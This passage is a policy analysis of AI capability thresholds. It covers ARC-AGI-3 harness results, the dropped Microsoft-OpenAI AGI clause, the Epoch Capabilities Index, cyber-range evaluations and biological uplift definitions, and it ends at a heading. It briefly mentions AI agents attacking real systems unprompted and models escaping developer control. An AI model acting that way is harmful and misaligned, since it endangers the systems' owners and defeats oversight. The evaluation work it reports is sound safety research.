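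The most useful row of the table for a planner might be long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Both OpenAI models scored zero on it. Developers compensate by giving models very long documents to read or letting them search for information, but Hendrycks and colleagues think these methods fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. A model that suddenly did well on this row could be much better at carrying out a long network intrusion, even if its total score had risen by only a few points.

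### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle environments on which GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than most people, tests something closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence. Each environment is a turn-based game without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then win without wasting moves. ARC Prize set its human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public.

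ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two leading models each scored below 0.5 percent in an earlier round of tests in 2026. On September 3, Astra scored 62.7 percent on one test setup and 99.9 percent on another.

The setups use different harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out the actions it chooses. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model relies on notes it writes for itself to carry information forward through the game. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

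The choice of harness mattered more than how much reasoning the model did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness, which it reached at maximum effort. More effort did not always raise the score in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 35.2 percent on the "none" setting and 17.5 percent on "low".

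OpenAI already knew that these features could have a large effect. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's release, describes similar changes to the testing of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, and TNW admits that its own coverage did too. But Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent, which is still eight times Sol's score.

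OpenAI claimed that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the benchmark had almost no room left to measure improvement. This is true of Astra's result with the Provider Adapter, but it scored less than two-thirds in the Standard harness, where ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve the games. ARC Prize reported both scores and called the model a step change, but did not call it AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had also said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The real world is more complicated and has no such limits. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill that a human can learn, and no set of games could test them all.

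Which score a planner should use depends on the question. The Standard harness is better for comparing American and Chinese models, because it tests them under the same conditions. The best available setup is better for estimating what a hostile intelligence service could do with a model, since the service would have no reason to use a worse one. The service might do even better with its own tools. In another setup, Astra could run code, and it wrote maze solvers, combat solvers and small software libraries for particular games.

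A capability threshold therefore has to specify the harness. If an agreement had triggered some action at 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have both met and missed the threshold on the same day, depending on the harness. The 1987 missile treaty dealt with a similar problem by measuring a cruise missile's range in its standard design. Negotiators could likewise specify a standard harness, but software is much easier to change than a missile. An inspector who instead used the developer's harness would have to trust part of it, because even ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning it preserves.

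Even if the harness were specified, it would be unclear what a high score means for security. The rules of ARC-AGI-3's games stay fixed, whereas a network's defenders can change the rules while an attacker is learning them. Astra's result is good evidence that it can learn in unfamiliar settings, which makes it more worrying as an attacker, but no score on the benchmark marks the point at which a power grid becomes unsafe.

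### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI's partnership included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the two companies described it. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The public definition of AGI at the time, in OpenAI's charter, includes no test.

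The companies later agreed on a more concrete definition. In December 2024, The Information reported the terms of an undisclosed 2023 agreement, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. AGI would exist only when OpenAI had developed systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Because this wording refers to profits a system could earn, the test still depended on a forecast and left room for dispute. The figure came from what OpenAI owed its investors and was not tied to any particular AI capability.

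In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). The panel addressed a conflict of interest, since OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration and Microsoft stood to lose. A panel can also make a vague standard workable if both sides accept its verdict.

The same agreement reduced how much depended on the panel's decision. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's exclusive arrangements with Microsoft still depended on AGI. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it,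 had not changed.

Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates. The expert panel had been part of their arrangement for six months. Under the terms announced on April 27, 2026, Microsoft has a nonexclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI makes capped payments to Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer exists, and The Decoder also reports its removal.

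The vagueness of AGI may not have been the main reason. The companies were renegotiating much of their relationship, and the new terms also let OpenAI sell its products through other cloud providers. But they were well placed to make a trigger work, with advantages including lawyers, access to the technology and a contract that a court could enforce. The US and Chinese governments would have lawyers, but they would lack that access and an enforceable contract.

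Governments can also use dates, as Congress did when it set a deadline for the steering committee's report. Everyone can tell when a date has arrived, and nobody gains by arguing that it hasn't. But a fixed date doesn't allow for surprises, so a government might schedule regular reviews of AI capabilities and also let officials call one early. To do that, officials would need some sign that a review was necessary.

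### One number from many benchmarks

A general measure of AI progress could provide that indication. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. The index combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains, but it is not designed to identify AGI.

The index lets Epoch compare AI models that have taken different tests. Researchers replace a test with a harder one once models get nearly everything right, so an old model and a new one may have few tests in common. Schools face the same problem when two groups of students take different exams. If some students took both, a statistician can use their results to estimate how much harder one exam was and then compare everyone. Epoch does this with AI models using item response theory, a method from educational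 testing.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation estimates three quantities at once: the capability of each model (*C*), the difficulty of each benchmark (*D*), and a slope (*α*) that describes how quickly scores on the benchmark rise as models improve. The expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50 percent. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a gentle slope of 0.08, so a model's expected score rises from 39 percent at an ECI of 140 to 59 percent at 150. An earlier ARC-AGI benchmark has a slope of 0.21, so the expected score rises from 25 to 72 percent over the same interval.

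Epoch's software looks for the values that best fit all the published results and reports an uncertainty range for each. To fix the scale, it assigns 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. These numbers are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 that the Celsius scale assigns to the freezing and boiling points of water. No number on the scale represents AGI or human ability.

The index avoids the argument over definitions but can still show whether progress is speeding up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, says the method could detect the kind of rapid acceleration in capabilities that might follow if AI systems automated AI research. This would be valuable to a government, since even Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of that possibility.

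It is harder to say what a given score means. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and provides charts that convert it into expected results on particular benchmarks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and notes that equal intervals need not represent equal amounts of ability. It argues that an increase in IQ from 115 to 130 is not really the same as one from 85 to 100. Similarly, a rise from 150 to 160 on the ECI might matter much more, or much less, than a rise from 140 to 150. Epoch also publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics, which would be unnecessary if the general one captured everything.

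### Whether AI abilities rise together

If AI abilities rise together, a planner could use a general measure such as the ECI to predict dangerous ones, but if they rise independently, tracking each danger separately would be safer. Psychologists have debated a similar question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general factor explained the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that the leading factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's test scores.

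AI models usually show a stronger pattern. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found this in an early study of 591 models on twelve tests, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). Krakauer puts the general factor's share of the variation in their data at about 66 percent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a large and varied set of benchmarks, found about half. All of these studies found one dominant factor, but they used different statistical methods, so the exact percentages are not comparable.

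AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, partly because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. Likewise, among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet read better because they are older. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models identically, but warns that comparing models from many different years raises the figure. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a proxy for model size.

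Researchers have tried to remove the effect of time from estimates of a general factor in AI benchmark scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed scores from a public leaderboard, mainly those of 96 model configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks. The leading factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the benchmarks' shared variation. After Zhu adjusted for the models' release dates, that share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to about 60 percent. Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 models on five benchmarks and found that the share fell from 90 to 77 percent. A substantial general factor remained in both cases, so time explains only part of it.

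There is also evidence of smaller, separate abilities beneath the general one. Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the others. Using three factors was slightly more accurate than using one with the simple linear methods that worked best, but a single factor did better with methods based on decision trees.

Krakauer goes further, claiming that the general factor has weakened since developers began building models specialized in reasoning. In his data, it accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among those from late 2024 onward. If the decline is real, a general index would be getting worse at predicting particular abilities, which would matter to planners. But the later group contains only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm the change.

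One of his supporting results is also weaker than it looks. After removing the general factor from five benchmarks, he found that the remaining scores were mostly negatively correlated, averaging −0.24, and took this as evidence of specialization. But the general factor weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to nearly zero. A high remaining score on one benchmark must then be offset by low ones on others. If the remaining scores vary by similar amounts across benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positively correlated, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, are better evidence that distinct abilities exist.

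Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch also found a second, weaker factor that it jokingly calls "Claudiness", because Anthropic's Claude models were unusually good at carrying out tasks on a computer but less good at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern fits Anthropic's priorities, so Epoch treats it as slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

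The two explanations have different consequences for security. If a deep ability drives progress, a company that trains a model to be a better office assistant will also make it better at hacking, even if it doesn't intend to. If progress is contingent, dangerous abilities will appear mainly where someone has paid to train them, and a planner could learn more from the data a developer is buying than from its models' average score. A state could also train a model for cyber offense without making it much better at anything else. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is closer to the truth, and the answer may vary by ability.

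Few of these studies test for dangerous knowledge, but two others do. *Safetywashing* (2024) found a correlation of about 0.88 between models' general capability and their knowledge of biological hazards. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models' chemical and biological knowledge, found that performance on general science questions can overstate what a model knows about the practical side of misuse. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, scored 16.8 percentage points lower on a set of 138 more specific questions than on the full set, and the much newer Kimi K3 scored 14.8 points lower. General capability seems to be a good guide to which models know most about biological hazards, but it is less reliable for judging how much they know.

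The second question matters more to a planner, and even a perfect correlation would not answer it. Suppose two abilities both score 50 on some scale and rise by 10 points a year. One helps attackers break into networks and becomes dangerous at 60, while the other helps people make pathogens and becomes dangerous at 90. The two are perfectly correlated, but the first becomes dangerous after one year and the second after four. A planner could use a general index to predict both dates, but only after testing each ability directly to find its threshold.

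The evidence therefore supports using a general measure to decide when to test a model, and specific measures to decide what to do. If a new model scored well above its predecessors on the ECI, an agency would have good reason to test it for cyber offense and biological uplift without waiting for the next scheduled review. A low score would be a weaker reason to put off testing, especially if the model came from a military laboratory that had trained it for one purpose and never submitted it to public benchmarks.

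## Cyber offense as a planning threshold

Cyber offense is probably the easiest dangerous ability to test directly. An evaluator can build a simulated company network, tell a model to take it over, and see whether it succeeds, without deciding whether the model is generally intelligent. In June 2026 the United States government ordered a secret test of cyber ability. A British agency was already publishing results from its own tests.

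### The American order

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect military and intelligence networks, decides which models qualify. The director must first consult other officials, including the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for cyber defense.

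The order gives no numerical threshold and does not describe the test, so people without a security clearance can identify a covered frontier model only by the NSA director's designation. But the order does specify which ability matters and who decides, while most definitions of AGI specify neither. The later switch to the term "super intelligence" did not affect the order, because the designation depends on test results.

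The designation is meant to give defenders a head start. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. A new clearinghouse led by the Treasury coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. If this works, a water company could find and fix flaws in its systems before criminals had an equally capable model.

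Everything the order asks of developers is voluntary. A company can decline to submit a model, and it can release one that the NSA has designated. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the review mandatory, and that a draft Trump declined to sign in May allowed 90 days instead of 30. He put off signing because he did not want to impede the American lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. The shorter period reduces the burden on companies, but many organizations take more than 30 days to install a patch.

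It is hard to tell how well the process works. The administration finalized its framework by the beginning of August but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or even say whether they had taken part. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive", but outsiders do not know whether Astra crossed the threshold. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some unresolved questions, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would affect the British tests, which depend on access to American models.

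The program's one known exclusion is models with publicly available weights, the internal parameters that anyone can then download and alter. The White House told leading developers in August that the program would not cover these models, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. The government can test such a model without permission once it is public, but by then attackers have it too. The developer also cannot withdraw the model or stop users from removing its safeguards. A head start would therefore help defenders more with these models than with the ones the program covers.

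In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) acknowledges that there is good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a public one could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. Developers could also train their models on a public test. But Hickok points out that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role, so smaller companies and independent researchers cannot find out what the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently.

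The NSA also sets the standard it applies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The agency may have a conflict of interest as well, because a lower threshold would give it early access to more models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has said that the agency wants "access to all the models", and it hopes to acquire the best ones faster for its own work.

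The Federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centers already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Their assessment would provide a second opinion without revealing the test, though it would not satisfy someone who wanted public results. The government would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants the government to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order has none, and a bank that gets a powerful model later than its competitor has reason to ask why.

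Developers may feel more pressure to take part than the word "voluntary" suggests. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, ten days after Trump signed the order, and lifted them on June 30. Other companies had no public threshold for judging what would bring the same treatment. Conner calls the administration's approach a "de facto" licensing system.

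### The British cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release, publishes much more. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks for practicing attack and defense. Its first widely reported range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI built it because shorter hacking challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack may require dozens of steps in sequence across several machines.

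Results can change quickly partly because the sequence is long, so a small improvement in reliability at each step can turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step and cannot recover from a failure. It must succeed at each step about 96.3 percent of the time to finish all 32 steps in 30 percent of its attempts, and about 98.4 percent of the time to finish in 60 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real models can retry.

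In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, had not completed it. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed the institute's other range, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both performed far better than earlier trends had suggested.

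Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete the attack, but too few to measure small differences. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and nine of their twenty combined attempts succeeded, luck alone would put the newer version at least this far ahead almost one time in five. A government that set its threshold at success in half of all attempts would have treated the two versions differently on this evidence. It would also have needed to know that there were two versions, since both had the same name.

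The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from a security company and advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

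AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reports that the two models solved Zero Energy in tests with the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks turned off.

| Model | Range | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts | – | – |
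| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No attempts | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed attempt | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 attempts | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Several headlines gave GPT-6.2 Astra's time as about five hours, which was its fastest attempt. The median is a better measure of usual performance, but the fastest attempt may matter more to a defender, because an attacker could run a dozen copies at once and needs only one to get in.

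The institute gave the models an objective and no further guidance. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on any earlier range. This behavior is evidence about general problem-solving as well as hacking, and it fits the view that broad improvements in reasoning also improve dangerous abilities. The institute did not have to settle whether Astra was AGI to learn that it could take over this network.

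Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists ways Zero Energy was easier than a real target. It had automated protection, but no security staff watched for intruders, and no human or AI responded to the attack. The institute had switched off one of the operating system's security features for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. The network was small and lacked the cloud services that most organizations now use, so the result may not apply to those organizations.

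Other conditions may have led the institute to underestimate the danger. The models might have done better with guidance from a human expert, better software tools or a larger budget. The institute therefore calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of what the models can do, but the findings don't show that they would do at least as well against a company with an alert security team, because the institute did not test that.

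### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

OpenAI has its own thresholds for cyber offense in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines what precautions a model needs. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level if it removes an obstacle to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model can reach "Critical" by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. At the Critical level it also needs them during development, because it is dangerous if someone steals it or if it escapes its developer's control.

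GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyber offense. The company did so as a precaution, although it had not established that the model met the definition. It added safeguards and started a program through which security professionals could apply for fuller access.

The Critical level affected OpenAI's internal work before it affected customers. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the designation on September 1 and began releasing Astra to selected organizations two days later. The designation determined who could use which parts of the model. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full cyber abilities.

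OpenAI began taking precautions when it could no longer rule out the danger. This trigger is better than one that requires proof, because the company can act before its tests are finished. It is also more practical than the AGI trigger in OpenAI's charter, because its staff can test Astra but would have to guess a competitor's chances of building AGI.

OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it writes the definitions, judges its own models and earns money by releasing them. Outside tests can reduce this problem. Zero Energy reports a test that comes close to the Critical definition, in which the institute gave Astra only an objective and the model found its own way through a hardened network. The result supports OpenAI's decision in September, although the network was simulated and the institute published its findings three months after the release.

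### Lead time

An official who buys new defenses needs to know what models will be able to do when the equipment arrives, which could easily be 24 months after the decision to buy. One way to estimate this is to track the longest cyber task that models can reliably complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. The UK institute at first estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, then revised the doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026.

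If the length doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

growth = 2^(*t*/*d*)

Over 24 months, a doubling time of 8 months gives three doublings, or 8-fold growth. A doubling time of 4.7 months gives just over five doublings, or about 34-fold growth. Suppose models can complete tasks that take an expert one hour when the official places the order. At the slower rate, by delivery they could complete tasks that take an expert a full working day. At the faster rate, they could complete tasks that take most of a working week.

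The difference could determine whether the purchase is useful. Suppose the official wants the new defenses in place before models can complete a 20-hour attack, the estimated length of The Last Ones. Starting from one hour, models would reach 20 hours in about 35 months at the slower rate, and the equipment would arrive 11 months early. At the faster rate, they would need about 20 months, and the equipment would arrive nearly 4 months late.

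Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 soon did better than either estimated rate predicted, and The Decoder reports that the jump was so large that it had become unclear whether progress could be forecast reliably. Two unusually good models don't establish a new rate, and progress might slow again. But an official who adopted the faster estimate in February would have had reason to doubt it by May.

Officials can make their plans less dependent on the estimate by deciding more often. Over six months, growth at the two rates would be about 1.7-fold and 2.4-fold. The faster forecast is only 44 percent higher than the slower one, whereas over 24 months it is more than four times as high. An agency could therefore buy defenses in stages and test new models before committing to each stage. This would not work for everything, since replacing an old control system in a power station may take years however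 the agency divides the contract.

Test builders have a similar problem. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, and at a doubling time of 4.7 months, the tasks that models can complete become about twice as long in that time. The institute designed the range to remain useful for longer, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every attempt, so it can no longer measure how much the next model improves. A government that ties a threshold to one range would need to start building a harder replacement before models solved the current one.

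### Acting on the results

On the day the Zero Energy results were published, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, told British organizations how to respond in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he wants them to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, disconnect services that do not need the internet, and take old systems offline if they cannot patch or monitor them. Engadget reports that he also advised them to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

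Haigh wrote that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. However, the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. He acknowledged that his advice was not new but said it was newly urgent. The advice is not binding, so a company with old equipment and a small budget can ignore it.

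Some of the firmest measures of 2026 did not depend on a threshold. CISA issued a binding directive to civilian agencies on June 10, eight days after Trump's order and well before the classified benchmark was due. Its stated reason was that AI was speeding up the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, according to Biometric Update. The European Central Bank gave the largest banks in the eurozone until October 31 to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports. In December the NSA urged agencies working with national security systems to upgrade their encryption after AI companies reported new findings. In a joint statement with two other offices, it said that recent advances in AI did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption, according to CBS News' *NSA urges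 agencies to strengthen defenses*.

These were no-regrets measures, so naming the danger was enough. A threshold is more useful when officials must decide how to handle a particular model, such as whether to ask for early access or which users should get its full abilities.

Any cyber threshold also leaves out many risks. The British ranges measure how well a model can attack when told to, so they are a poor guide to whether it would attack without being told, as some AI agents did to real systems in 2026. The American order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model, and the order would not give the government early access to it.

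Representatives Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Mike Lawler of New York introduced a bill in November that would close part of this gap. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension, and a developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

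The bill's reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyber threats, but testing a model for these weapons risks is harder. The NSA can let a model finish an attack on a simulated network and see whether it worked, but no responsible evaluator would let someone finish making a pathogen to test the model's advice.

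## Biological uplift as a planning threshold

Researchers usually judge the biological danger of an AI system by its uplift, meaning how much better a person can do with the system than with their other tools alone. But "uplift" is almost as open to interpretation as "AGI" until someone specifies who is being helped, what other tools they have, what they are trying to do, and how much improvement meets the threshold.

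### What a definition of uplift has to settle

A model that explains laboratory basics could help an undergraduate a great deal and a virology professor hardly at all, while a model that proposes original research ideas could do the reverse. OpenAI treats these as two separate dangers, "novice uplift" and "expert enhancement", according to *Risky Business*, an analysis from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

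The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose each year's best model makes a novice 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the previous year's model did. An evaluator who compared each new model only with the last one would never find more than this small improvement, but after five years the novice would be about 2.5 times as likely to succeed as at the start (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49). Comparing every model with a fixed baseline would show the total increase, but over time that baseline becomes a less realistic picture of what people could do without the new model.

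The task can be anything from answering written questions to completing weeks of laboratory work. The amount of uplift can also be stated as a multiple or as an absolute increase. If one model raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, it quadruples the chance but adds only three successes per thousand attempts. If a second model raises the chance from 20 percent to 30 percent, it multiplies the chance by only 1.5 but adds a hundred successes per thousand. The first model would meet a threshold of "double the chance of success", but the second would not.

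### How OpenAI and Anthropic word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which also contains its cyber levels, settles three of the four choices for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the High level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. But the framework sets no numerical threshold for "meaningful". A model reaches the Critical level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without people if connected to the right equipment.

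To decide whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. A group of senior staff then weighs the results with any other evidence, using what the company calls "holistic judgment", and makes a recommendation that OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. OpenAI can therefore decide that a model with such a score has not reached the High level, and it can treat a model as High when the evidence is incomplete.

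OpenAI had already announced that it expected upcoming models to reach the High level of biological capability, and was working on safeguards, when it released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025. The system could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat it as High as a precaution. OpenAI used almost the same sentence about GPT-5 in August. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards for ChatGPT agent included refusing suspicious prompts and flagging potentially unsafe requests for expert review.

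Precaution makes sense when a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger. If ChatGPT agent was harmless, OpenAI's precaution meant unnecessary refusals for some biologists, but if it was dangerous, waiting for proof might have meant waiting until someone used it in an attack. The case for precaution is weaker at the Critical level, where OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, so a false alarm could do a great deal of harm.

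A precautionary designation also shows only that a company could not rule out the danger, and whether it can do so depends on the quality of its tests as well as on the model. An honest company with poor tests would have to designate more models than an honest one with good tests. Once a company has designated one model on this basis, it will probably have to designate nearly every stronger one. An analyst who read that ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 were both designated High could not tell which was more dangerous, or whether either had crossed the threshold.

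Anthropic similarly released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025 because its tests could not rule out dangerous uplift, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). Its 2026 policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, a model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a first degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain weapons that could cause catastrophic damage and to deploy them. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons.

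Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, partly because, according to the notes, the model's information could save even experts substantial time. That is troubling, but it is only indirect evidence about CB-1, which concerns non-experts. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was treating a later model, Claude Opus 5, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In June it had said, with some uncertainty, that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, gave "limited" uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but neither "limited" nor "significantly" is defined by a number.

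The CB-2 finding also depends on a definition that changed during the year. Anthropic (2026) reports in its policy's version history that on May 26 it revised the threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' policies, the old wording referred to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new standard seems harder to meet. A model that halved the time a competent team needed, without replacing the best specialist in the field, could plausibly have met the old standard and would fail the new one. Anyone who compares Anthropic's findings from before and after the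 change needs to know which standard applied.

CB-2 is also much harder to test than CB-1. Researchers can recruit a hundred undergraduates, but most fields don't have a hundred world-leading specialists, and nobody could responsibly ask them to design a new weapon. A company therefore has to rely on experts' opinions of the model's ideas. According to *Section 2* of a related set of notes, Anthropic's policy now puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. The notes add that the assessment of Mythos Preview involved "judgment calls", because the model had reached the top of the scale on many of the more concrete tests.

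### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

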